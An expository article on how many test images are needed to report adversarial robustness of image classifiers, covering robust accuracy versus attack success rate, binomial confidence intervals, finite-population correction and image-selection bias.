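# Reporting Adversarial Robustness from Small Test Samples: How Many Images Are Enough and How to Compare Attack Success and Running Time

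## What a robustness score measures and why it often rests on few images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and researchers have known since about 2013 that changing a picture's pixels very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, can make these networks give a wrong label. An adversarial example is an input changed in this way, within stated limits, so that the model gives a wrong output. An attack is the procedure that finds the change. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right label under attack, and researchers report it as a score, usually a percentage. People who build defended models use these scores to show that their models resist attacks, and people who design attacks use them to show that a new attack succeeds more often or finishes sooner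 than older ones.

The images usually come from a public dataset. CIFAR-10 has a test set of 10,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has a validation set of 50,000 larger photographs in a thousand classes. Before the attack, the evaluator has to fix a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model, and the permitted changes to the image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. The permitted changes are usually limited by a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, the usual setting for CIFAR-10, each colour value of each pixel may change by at most 8 steps on the scale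 from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change.

The evaluator then runs the attack on each image, records whether the model still labels the altered image correctly, and averages the results.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Two averages are in use, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines them as shown below. C is the classifier, xᵢ is one of N test images, yᵢ is its true label, and A(xᵢ) is the image after the attack. The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

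$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(C(A(x_i)) = y_i\big)$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(C(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ C(A(x_i)) \neq y_i\big)$$

M is the number of images that the model labels correctly before any attack. Robust accuracy thus has all test images in the denominator, and the attack success rate only those that the attack could still spoil. If the evaluator counts every image that the model already gets wrong as lost, the two are linked:

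$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{M}{N}\,\big(1 - \text{attack success rate}\big)$$

The choice of denominator can change a robustness score by several percentage points. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked a defence that cleans every picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classification. They started from 64 images that the system labelled correctly, and late in the attack it still labelled 28.1% of them correctly on average. Without an attack, the system labels 70.7% of images correctly, so its robust accuracy over all images is 0.707 × 0.281, or 19.9%. Comparing the 28.1% with another paper's robust accuracy would overstate the defence's robustness by about eight points.

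Papers also differ in which images they count, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states which ones. For targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives one particular wrong label, Dong and colleagues divide by all N images. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must classify the original image correctly.

### Kinds of attack

A fixed-budget attack looks for an error within one given ε. In practice it searches the permitted images for the one with the highest loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so it gives a distance for each image. The evaluator can compute robust accuracy at any ε from those distances by counting the attack as failed wherever the distance exceeds ε, so one run gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε. To draw the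 same curve with a fixed-budget attack, Dong and colleagues run a binary search over ε on every image. Neither search problem can usually be solved exactly in practice, which is why there are so many competing attacks.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. A gradient step typically takes two model calls, one forward pass and one backward pass. In a query-based attack, they cannot see inside the model. They send in images and read the output, which is either the class probabilities or only the predicted label. Each request counts as one query.

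### What one image costs

Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to need up to 100 or 1,000 gradient steps per image. They consider more than 100,000 queries not unusual for attacks without gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used between 100 and 10,000 steps to attack defences from a leading conference.

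*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, now a standard test. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, the usual step-by-step white-box method. One takes 100 steps, and the other takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels. Together they make 2,000 model calls. The third, a minimum-norm attack, adds another 900 steps, and the fourth makes up to 5,000 queries. An image that none of the attacks breaks therefore requires well over 7,000 model calls.

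Randomised defences take even more computation to evaluate. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022) proposed DiffPure, which adds noise to the incoming picture and uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the attacker's change. The output varies from run to run, so an attacker has to average the gradient over several random draws. *ADBM* (2024) evaluated DiffPure using 200 steps with 20 draws each, or 4,000 gradients per image, each computed through dozens of denoising steps. Three repetitions on 512 images require about 6 million gradients, and on the full CIFAR-10 test set they would require 120 million. Räber and colleagues needed two A100 graphics processors for two days to attack their 64 images. At that rate of 16 images per processor per day, a single processor would need two months for 1,000 images.

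An evaluator who cannot run the full evaluation can weaken the attack or attack fewer images. Most attack fewer images, which is the better choice because the resulting error is easier to estimate.

### Sample sizes in published papers

Nie and colleagues measured DiffPure's ordinary accuracy on whole test sets but its robust accuracy on only 512 random images, because robust evaluation required so much computation. A year later, Lee and Kim (2023) cited DiffPure's settings and used 512 images to test defences of this type in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. *ADBM* also uses 512, which had become a convention. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tested a classifier that reads several resolutions of a picture at once and combines the predictions of its inner layers. They used 128 images for quick checks and 1,024 for detailed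 ones.

| Year | Paper | Images attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Athalye and colleagues | CIFAR-10: all 10,000; ImageNet: 1,000 at random |
| 2019 | Dong and colleagues | CIFAR-10: all 10,000; ImageNet: 1,000 at random |
| 2020 | Croce and Hein | CIFAR-10: all 10,000, but 1,000 for one costly defence; ImageNet: 1,000 |
| 2022 | Nie and colleagues | 512 at random |
| 2023 | Lee and Kim | 512 at random for diffusion defences |
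| 2024 | *ADBM* | CIFAR-10: 512 at random, attacked three times |
| 2024 | Fort and Lakshminarayanan | 128 (quick) and 1,024 (detailed); 128 or 512 for the main results |
| 2025 | Räber and colleagues | ImageNet: all 50,000 for most attacks; 100 and 64 against a diffusion defence |

Sample sizes shrink as attacks require more computation. In a single paper by Räber and colleagues, the sample falls from 50,000 images to 64 as the defence takes more computation to attack. Several of the small samples (64, 128, 512 and 1,024) are powers of two, which are common batch sizes on graphics processors. This suggests that researchers chose them more from computing habit than to make the score precise enough.

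### Two errors in every score

Let R be the model's true robust accuracy: the share of all images of the relevant kind on which no permitted change causes an error. Let R_A be the share on which one particular attack A fails to cause an error, and let R̂ be the published average over the N tested images. Then

$$\hat{R} - R = (\hat{R} - R_A) + (R_A - R)$$

The difference R̂ − R_A is the sampling error. It arises because the tested images may happen to be easier or harder than the rest, so it can have either sign. With random sampling, its typical size shrinks as N grows, but halving it takes four times as many images.

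The difference R_A − R comes from the weakness of the attack. It can never be negative, because any adversarial example the attack finds does exist. But an attack can miss examples that exist, so a weak attack always makes the model look more robust than it is. Testing ten times as many images would give a more precise estimate of R_A but would not change this gap.

Nie and colleagues' results show sampling error unusually clearly. They ran AutoAttack on 11 published CIFAR-10 models with their 512 images and compared the results with the scores on RobustBench, the public ranking of defended classifiers. Ten of the 11 models scored higher on the subset. The differences ranged from 0.1 points below the RobustBench score to 3.0 points above it, with a mean of 1.2 above. Because all 11 models were tested on the same images, a slightly easy sample raised nearly all the scores, but by different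 amounts, and two pairs of neighbouring models changed places. Nie and colleagues remark that most of the scores do not change much. That is reasonable for their own comparison, which uses the same subset throughout and claims a lead of about five points over the best models trained without extra data. It would not be reasonable for a lead of two points, or for comparing a subset score with a score from the full test set.

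Weak attacks can cause much larger errors than small samples do. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and found a robust accuracy more than 10 points below the original claim for 13 of them, and more than 30 points below for eight. Some of the original claims rested on subsets of the test set, so sampling error may explain a little of the difference, but not 30 points. One CIFAR-10 model in their table had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the simpler of AutoAttack's two gradient attacks and 0.00% under the other. Both figures come from the full test set of 10,000 images, so the gap isn't due to sampling.

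Both errors can also affect the same result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 78.13% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their best model, against 73.71% for the leader of the RobustBench ranking, and claimed an improvement of about five points. Their figure comes from 128 images, of which the model classified 100 correctly under attack. The lead is fewer than six images, and the competitor's score comes from the ranking, not from the same 128 images. Räber and colleagues recount that another team later used attacks tailored to this defence and showed that it was still very vulnerable. A larger sample could have settled whether the lead was real under AutoAttack, but it could not have exposed this vulnerability.

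### What the 2019 checklist asks for

Carlini and colleagues published the field's best-known checklist for evaluating defences. Its items include stating a threat model, adapting attacks to the defence, confirming that doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate, and reporting every attack setting. The version of 18 February 2019 has no minimum number of test images and no rule for error bars.

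Carlini and colleagues mention sample size only in passing. They recommend checking about a hundred images, each with a few hundred thousand random changes, to test whether random noise finds errors that the real attack has missed. They also say that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to measure *average-case* robustness, but that this approach does not work for the worst case. That comment is about searching for the worst permitted change to an image. It does not justify averaging a worst-case score over a few hundred images, and it does not include an estimate of the resulting error. They warn that a mathematical proof of robustness for a specific set of images proves nothing about any other image. This is the strictest form of the sampling problem, but they do not use it to give advice on sample size.

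The omission made sense at the time. Athalye and colleagues had just completely circumvented six of nine defences from one conference, and a drop from a high score to zero is clear without an error bar. They also described an asymmetry behind such collapses, which is that a defender must show that no attack works while an attacker needs only one that does. The checklist addresses the defender's task, but an evaluator can follow every item on it with 100 images and no statement of sampling error.

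## Deciding how many images to test

An evaluator can work out the sampling error of a robustness score from the score and the number of images tested, without repeating the evaluation. This works because each image gives a yes-or-no result, and the spread of such results depends only on the proportion that are yes.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose the evaluator draws n images at random and attacks each of them. Let p be the share of all images of this kind on which the model withstands that attack. For each image, let Xᵢ be 1 if the model still gives the right label and 0 if it doesn't. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average of Xᵢ² is p, the same as the average of Xᵢ, and the variance is

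$$\mathrm{Var}(X_i) = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Variances of independent outcomes add up, so the sum of n outcomes has variance n·p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n to get the score divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent outcomes roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and a normal quantity lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre 95% of the time. The evaluator does not know p and puts the measured score p̂ in its place. That gives the textbook 95% confidence interval, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). The number after the ± is the half-width. In percentage points, it comes to:

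| Images | p = 50% | p = 30% or 70% | p = 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| 128 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The interval is widest at p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest, so the 50% column is the safe one for planning. At a score of 30% or 70%, the interval is less than a tenth narrower. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's score of 78.13% on 128 images has a half-width of 7.2 points, which is larger than their claimed lead of about five points.

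Solving for n gives the number of images for a chosen half-width h:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2} \approx \frac{3.84\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

At p = 0.5, an evaluator needs 385 images for a margin of ±5 points, 2,401 for ±2 points and 9,604 for ±1 point. If an earlier evaluation or a small pilot suggests a score near 90%, the same margins require 139, 865 and 3,458 images.

The n in these formulas is the number of different images in the denominator of the score. If an evaluator draws 1,000 images and the model misclassifies 150 of them before any attack, n is 850 for the attack success rate. Attacking the same 512 images three times takes as much computation as attacking 1,536 different ones, but n stays at 512. The formulas also assume a random draw, so they do not hold for the first 500 images in a file or for a hand-picked set. They cover only sampling error, not the error from a weak attack.

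### Where the simple interval fails

If a model still labels 3 of 100 images correctly after a strong attack, the simple interval for its robust accuracy runs from −0.3% to 6.3%, even though robust accuracy can't be negative. If the model labels none correctly, p̂ and the standard error are both 0, and the interval shrinks to a single point, although a test of 100 images still leaves uncertainty about the true value.

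These are symptoms of a more general problem with the simple interval's coverage, which is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. For a 95% interval, coverage should be about 95%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the simple interval's coverage exactly and found that it can change sharply with a small change in the true share. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% if the true share is 10.6%, but only 91.1% if the true share is 10.7%.

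An evaluator who counts 6 successes in 100 gets an upper limit of 10.65%, which covers a true share of 10.6% but not 10.7%. Exactly 6 successes occur in about 4% of samples, so coverage falls by about four points when the true share passes that limit. For a true share of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found that coverage fell from 94.5% with 591 trials to 79.2% with 592, because the interval for a single success no longer included the true share.

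The usual textbook rule for when to use the simple interval does not help much. It requires the expected numbers of successes and failures to both be at least 5 or 10. With 40 trials and a true share of 50%, both expected counts are 20, but coverage is only 91.9%.

The same problem now arises in machine-learning evaluations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested intervals for language-model benchmarks, where each answer is right or wrong, just as each image survives an attack or doesn't. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 test results for each, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed outcomes thousands of times to estimate their spread, also fell short of 95%, so the extra computation did not fix the problem.

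The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all possible accuracies. The simple interval does worst near 0 and 1, so the average can understate the problem for papers that propose attacks, which often report robust accuracies close to zero.

### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The simple interval goes wrong because it takes the standard error from the measured score. The Wilson interval avoids this by testing each candidate value of p with that value's own standard error. It contains every p for which

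$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits. With x successes in n images and z = 1.96, they are

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

The centre is slightly closer to 50% than p̂ is. The limits always stay between 0% and 100%, and the width is always greater than zero.

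The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the p at which the probability of x or more successes is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the p at which the probability of x or fewer is 2.5%. (If x = 0, the lower limit is 0, and if x = n, the upper limit is 1.) Its coverage is never below 95% but is often well above it, so the interval tends to be wider than necessary.

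| Successes in 100 | Simple | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 50 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 39.8% to 60.2% |

For mid-range scores, the choice of interval hardly matters, and any of the three is far better than the usual practice of reporting none.

For 40 trials or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative with very similar limits. Above 40, they suggest the Agresti–Coull interval because it is simpler, though it is never shorter than Wilson's. At the 95% level, the evaluator adds two successes and two failures, then applies the textbook formula. For example, 3 in 100 becomes 5 in 104, which gives an interval of 0.7% to 8.9%. In a follow-up, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*,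 Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found that three of the four alternatives they analysed are shorter on average than the simple interval unless the true share is near 0 or 1.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Wilson, or a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all accuracies are equally likely. They deliberately name no sample size above which the simple interval becomes safe, because that depends on the true accuracy. This seems right, so it makes sense to use Wilson at every sample size. The free Python library SciPy computes both the Wilson and the Clopper–Pearson limits in one line.

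The one exception is when robust accuracy is close to zero. Brown and colleagues showed that the Wilson interval's coverage drops to about 84% when the true share is close to 0.18/n, which for 100 images means a robust accuracy of about 0.2%. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", which is true for ordinary scores, but its guaranteed 95% coverage justifies a slightly wider interval when a paper's main claim is that an attack reduces robust accuracy to almost zero.

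### When no image survives

Attack papers like to report a robust accuracy of 0%. If the true share is p, the chance that none of n random images survives is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still compatible with that result at the 95% level solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 0 survivors in 100 images, the one-sided upper limit is 2.95%, so the evaluator can claim a robust accuracy below about 3%. The two-sided intervals in the table reach 3.6% or 3.7% because they allow only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side.

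To claim with 95% confidence that robust accuracy is below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 images, and the attack must succeed on all of them. Claiming that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. If even one image survives the attack, this calculation no longer applies and the evaluator has to go back to the ordinary formulas. By the same reasoning, a model that withstands the attack on all 100 images has a robust accuracy of at least 97% against that attack, again with 95% confidence.

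A hundred images are therefore enough to refute a defence. If its designers claim 60% robust accuracy and an attack breaks 100 of 100 images, the remaining uncertainty of three points does not matter. The same hundred images would be nearly useless for showing that the defence reaches 60% rather than 55%.

### The full test set or new images

A score from a subset can estimate either the score on the full test set, which the evaluator would have measured with more computing time, or the score on new images of the same kind that the model would be given in use. These two estimates need different standard errors.

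The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) is for new images. For the full test set it is too large, because every tested image is itself part of the set and leaves less of it unknown. Let T be the size of the full set, and suppose the evaluator draws n images without drawing any twice. Two outcomes in such a sample are slightly negatively correlated, since using up a surviving image leaves fewer survivors among the rest. The size of the effect follows from the fact that the total over all T images is fixed and so has zero variance:

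$$T\,p(1-p) + T(T-1)\,\mathrm{Cov} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{Cov} = -\frac{p(1-p)}{T-1}$$

Adding up the variances and covariances of n outcomes and dividing by n² then gives

$$SE_{\text{full set}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{T-n}{T-1}}$$

Statisticians call the second root the finite-population correction. For 512 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images it is 0.974, which hardly matters. For 5,000 of them it is 0.707, and it cuts the half-width at p = 0.5 from 1.4 points to 1.0. For all 10,000 it is zero, as it should be, because nothing is left to estimate. These are the numbers of images for p = 0.5:

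| Half-width | New images | Full CIFAR-10 test set (10,000) | Full ImageNet validation set (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 370 | 382 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,937 | 2,292 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 4,900 | 8,057 |

An evaluator can use the correction when comparing a subset score with an entry on RobustBench, because the goal is to estimate the full-set score. The correction doesn't apply to a claim that a model "resists 70% of attacks", since that claim is about new images.

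Even a complete evaluation leaves uncertainty about new images. The RobustBench leader that Fort and Lakshminarayanan used for comparison scored exactly 73.71% on the 10,000 test images under that attack. As an estimate for new images, this figure has a margin of error of ±0.9 points, and only if the test set resembles a random draw of such images. The second decimal place identifies the model's entry in the ranking but is not a reliable measure of its behaviour on other images.

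### DiffPure's check of its 512 images

The comparison with RobustBench in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* covers 11 CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ norm, 10 under the ℓ2 norm, and four ImageNet models. Nie and colleagues conclude that the gap is below 1.5 points for most models, that the methods' relative performance stays the same, and that evaluating on the subset is "both efficient and effective".

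One of the ImageNet models scores 31.06% on the subset and 29.22% on RobustBench. With p = 0.2922 and n = 512, the standard error is 2.0 points, and the finite-population correction for 50,000 images changes almost nothing. The gap of 1.84 points is a little under one standard error, and random sampling often produces gaps of this size. The model classified 159 of the 512 images correctly under attack, compared with about 150 expected from the RobustBench score.

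The other models fit the same pattern:

| Models | Number | Gaps above 1.5 points | Average change on the subset | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 11 | 5 | +1.2 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 10 | 2 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4 | 2 | +1.6 | 2.9 |

Of the 25 gaps, 16 are below 1.5 points, which supports the word "most". The largest, 3.0 points, is about 1.4 standard errors. The gaps don't suggest a faulty subset, but they also show nothing beyond what the formula predicts. Anyone could have calculated before running an attack that 512 images would give typical errors of about two points.

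The number 25 also makes the check look stronger than it is. Each dataset has one shared subset, so the table's results rest on little more than two random draws of images. A different draw of 512 images could have shifted the scores by other amounts and in the other direction.

The claim about relative performance is only roughly true. Two pairs of ℓ2 models switch order, in addition to the two pairs of ℓ∞ models. In all four pairs, the RobustBench scores differ by less than one point, and every pair further apart keeps its order. But the gap between two models can change considerably even when their order stays the same. The better of two ImageNet models from the same 2020 paper leads by 3.2 points on RobustBench and by 1.4 on the subset.

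Subtracting the average change for the ℓ∞ models would not reliably correct for the subset's easier images. The ℓ2 models on CIFAR-10 show no average change, so the shift depends on the models and the threat model as well as on the images. The shift for DiffPure itself is unknown because nobody ran the full-set evaluation that the subset was meant to replace.

So the subset is good enough for detecting large differences between models tested on the same images, but the check does not justify omitting the sampling error. Nie and colleagues report DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70.64% ± 0.39. The ±0.39 cannot include the error from sampling images, because the standard error for 512 images is already 2.0 points. The Wilson interval runs from 66.6% to 74.4%, so a reader who takes ±0.39 as the total uncertainty will trust the score far too much.

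### Measuring distances instead of yes or no

Counting only how many images are still classified correctly at a fixed ε discards information, because an image misclassified after a tiny change counts the same as one that needs a change just under ε. Evaluators who know how large a change each image needs can use those distances, and may then need fewer images.

In 2025, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, proposed a score built on such distances. They start from the critical epsilon of an image, the largest perturbation size up to which no permitted change makes the model err. The robustness margin at level σ is the perturbation size ε_σ below which a share σ of the critical epsilons lies:

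$$P(\varepsilon^* < \varepsilon_\sigma) = \sigma$$

With σ = 0.05, the margin is the perturbation size that 95% of correctly classified images withstand. Robust accuracy instead measures the share of images that withstand a perturbation of a fixed size.

They give two ways to put a confidence interval around the margin. The non-parametric estimator makes no assumption about how the critical epsilons are distributed. The evaluator sorts the n values from smallest to largest. How many of them lie below the true margin is again a count of yes-or-no outcomes, each with probability σ, so the binomial distribution shows which places in the sorted list probably enclose the margin. For a confidence level of 1 − α, these are the places

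$$l = B^{-1}(\alpha/2;\,n,\sigma)+1, \qquad u = B^{-1}(1-\alpha/2;\,n,\sigma)+1$$

where B⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative binomial distribution. With 100 images, σ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the interval runs from the second-smallest critical epsilon to the eleventh-smallest.

The parametric estimator assumes that the logarithms of the critical epsilons follow a normal distribution, as earlier work by some of the same researchers suggested. The evaluator computes the mean m and standard deviation s of the logarithms, and the limits for ln ε_σ are

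$$m - t^{-1}(1-\alpha/2;\,n-1,\delta)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \quad\text{and}\quad m - t^{-1}(\alpha/2;\,n-1,\delta)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

Here t⁻¹ is the inverse of the noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and δ = −√n·Φ⁻¹(σ), with Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution. The method needs fewer images because every image contributes to m and s, including the many far from the margin.

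To compare the parametric and non-parametric estimators, Kielhöfer and colleagues used three networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They computed critical epsilons with a verifier, a program that proves the absence of errors. They drew samples of 10 to 850 of these values, 1,000 times for each size, and checked how often the intervals for two networks did not overlap and ranked the networks correctly. The parametric estimator needed about 100 images to identify the more robust network reliably, and the non-parametric one needed at least 200. With too few images, both usually gave overlapping intervals and seldom ranked the wrong network as more robust. With fewer than 20 images, the non-parametric estimator became unreliable and sometimes gave non-overlapping intervals for two equally robust networks.

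The zero-success formula gives a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of 20 images has a critical epsilon below the true 5% margin. When this happens, even the smallest critical epsilon in the sample is too large, so no value in the sorted list can serve as a valid lower limit. Reducing that chance to 2.5% takes 72 images.

The figures of 100 and 200 images depend on how far apart these three small networks are, so they don't apply generally, and closer networks would need more images. The experiment drew samples with replacement from a fixed pool of at most 1,000 values per network, so it measures how well a sample recovers that pool, not how well it predicts new images. The parametric estimator's advantage also depends on the logarithms being close to normal at the low end, where the margin lies, and three networks are weak evidence for that.

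Verifiers usually cannot handle large ImageNet models, so an evaluator would have to use distances from a minimum-norm attack. Those distances can be too large, and the interval would then be as narrow as before but centered on a margin that overstates the model's robustness.

Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend adding images step by step until the two intervals no longer overlap. This saves computation, but an evaluator who checks after every batch has many chances to stop when the intervals have separated only by chance. Kielhöfer and colleagues did not measure this risk, because they assessed each sample size separately. It is safer to set the number of images beforehand, or at least to limit the checks to a few sample sizes chosen in advance.

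### From the claim to the number of images

The number of images needed depends on what the paper will claim, so the evaluator should draft that claim first.

If the report gives a score, the evaluator chooses the half-width h of the 95% confidence interval that readers need and tests n = 3.84·p(1 − p)/h² images, where p is the expected score, or 0.5 if there is no better estimate.

If the sentence says that a score lies above or below some threshold, that number is too small. Suppose the true score is exactly h above the threshold. The measured score falls below the true one about half the time, and the interval then includes the threshold. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the true score has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors away. With d as the expected distance from the threshold, this gives

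$$n = \frac{7.85\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

An evaluator who expects a robust accuracy of 65% and wants to show that it exceeds 60% needs about 715 images, not the 350 that the half-width formula gives. If the claim is only about the CIFAR-10 test set, the finite-population correction lowers this to about 670.

Testing n = 3/u images is enough to support the claim that an attack breaks practically every image, provided that none survives. Here u is the highest robust accuracy at which the claim would still hold. Ranking two attacks on the same images requires a separate calculation, because only the images on which one attack succeeds and the other fails can show which is stronger.

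The paper should print n and the Wilson interval next to the score. If the attack is too slow to run on the required n images, the evaluator has to make a weaker claim. For example, when 18 of 64 images survive, the Wilson interval runs from 19% to 40%. This supports the claim that the defence fails on more than half of images, but not that it is weaker than a rival that scores 33%.

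## Choosing which images to test

The interval formulas hold only if every image in the larger set had the same chance of entering the sample. Suppose instead that image i enters with probability πᵢ and that these probabilities average π̄. If Xᵢ is again the 0-or-1 outcome for image i and p the true share, the score averages over repeated samples approximately

$$p + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi_i, X_i)}{\bar\pi}$$

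The second term is the selection bias. It is positive if easily defended images are more likely to enter the sample. It does not depend on n, so a larger sample chosen in the same way gives a narrower interval around the same wrong value. A random draw makes all the πᵢ equal, so the covariance is zero even if the images differ greatly in difficulty.

### Taking the first files

ImageNet's validation set is usually stored in one folder per class, with 50 images in each. A script that loads the first 1,000 files gets only 20 classes, and in the standard order all of them are fish or birds. CIFAR-10's test file mixes the classes, so taking its first 500 images is less of a problem.

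Classes can differ widely in difficulty. In *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019) attacked the 39,156 ImageNet validation images that a standard classifier labelled correctly, then smoothed the attacked images with various filters and classified them again. With anisotropic diffusion, a filter that blurs surfaces but keeps edges, the classifier got 72.2% right. Accuracy on individual classes ranged from under 20% to almost 100%. With about 39 images per class, chance alone would give the class scores a standard deviation of about 7 points, which is far too little to explain a class below 20%. The attack did not account for the filter, so the 72.2% is a poor measure of robustness, but the spread between classes is still informative.

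Suppose the class accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points. If an evaluator picked 20 classes at random and attacked all 1,000 of their images, the standard error would be 15/√20, or 3.4 points, compared with 1.4 points for 1,000 images drawn at random from all classes. The 20 classes would give only about as much precision as 180 randomly drawn images. This calculation also assumes that the classes are chosen at random, which is not true of fish and birds.

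The remedy is to draw images at random from the whole set with a fixed seed, the number that starts the computer's random generator. The evaluator has to choose the seed before seeing any results. Trying five seeds and reporting the best result raises the score by 1.16 standard errors on average, or 2.6 percentage points for 512 images and a score near 50%. The same seed can select different images if the library version or the file order changes. The paper should therefore publish each image's index, meaning its position in the official dataset, so that others can attack the same images.

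### Keeping only confidently classified images

Many evaluators attack only images that several models classify correctly, and some also require high confidence. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) ran the largest study of the effects of this filtering, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. They used seven ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to two vision transformers, and kept the 19,025 validation images that all seven classified correctly. They ran three attacks: PGD (projected gradient descent); MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to similar steps; and CW, which looks for a small ℓ2 change. All the results are for transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on one model and tries it on another.

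Ozbulak and colleagues measured confidence by the ratio of the second-largest class probability to the largest. A low ratio means a confident prediction. These are the average success rates of adversarial examples built on the larger transformer and tried on AlexNet:

| Images | PGD | CW | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident tenth | 1.7% | 0.0% | 80.6% |
| Most confident quarter | 4.7% | 0.2% | 83.2% |
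| All 19,025 | 34.2% | 12.5% | 94.2% |
| Least confident quarter | 75.1% | 41.5% | 97.5% |
| Least confident tenth | 88.2% | 62.4% | 98.9% |

An evaluator who kept only the most confident tenth of images would report that PGD almost never succeeds. This choice would also shrink PGD's lead over CW from 22 points on all images to less than 2.

The perturbation budget was 38/255, almost ten times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, so these figures don't apply to white-box attacks on defended models. For about half the images, plain noise or a contrast change of that size changed at least one model's predicted label. The full range of difficulty is probably wider than the table shows, because the 19,025 images are only 38% of the validation set and the filter had already removed those that were hard for any of the seven models.

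Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, assembled a set of more than 15,000 images that resist attack. They downloaded about a million pictures from Flickr, 1,000 for each ImageNet class, and drew the robust images from the 434,337 that three classifiers all labelled correctly. Under PGD with ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, an undefended ResNet still labelled 99.8% of the robust images correctly, but none of a comparison set of non-robust ones. With a defence that applies random image transformations, the figures were 93.9% and 5.9%. They chose these sets to be extreme, and ordinary samples differ much less from one another.

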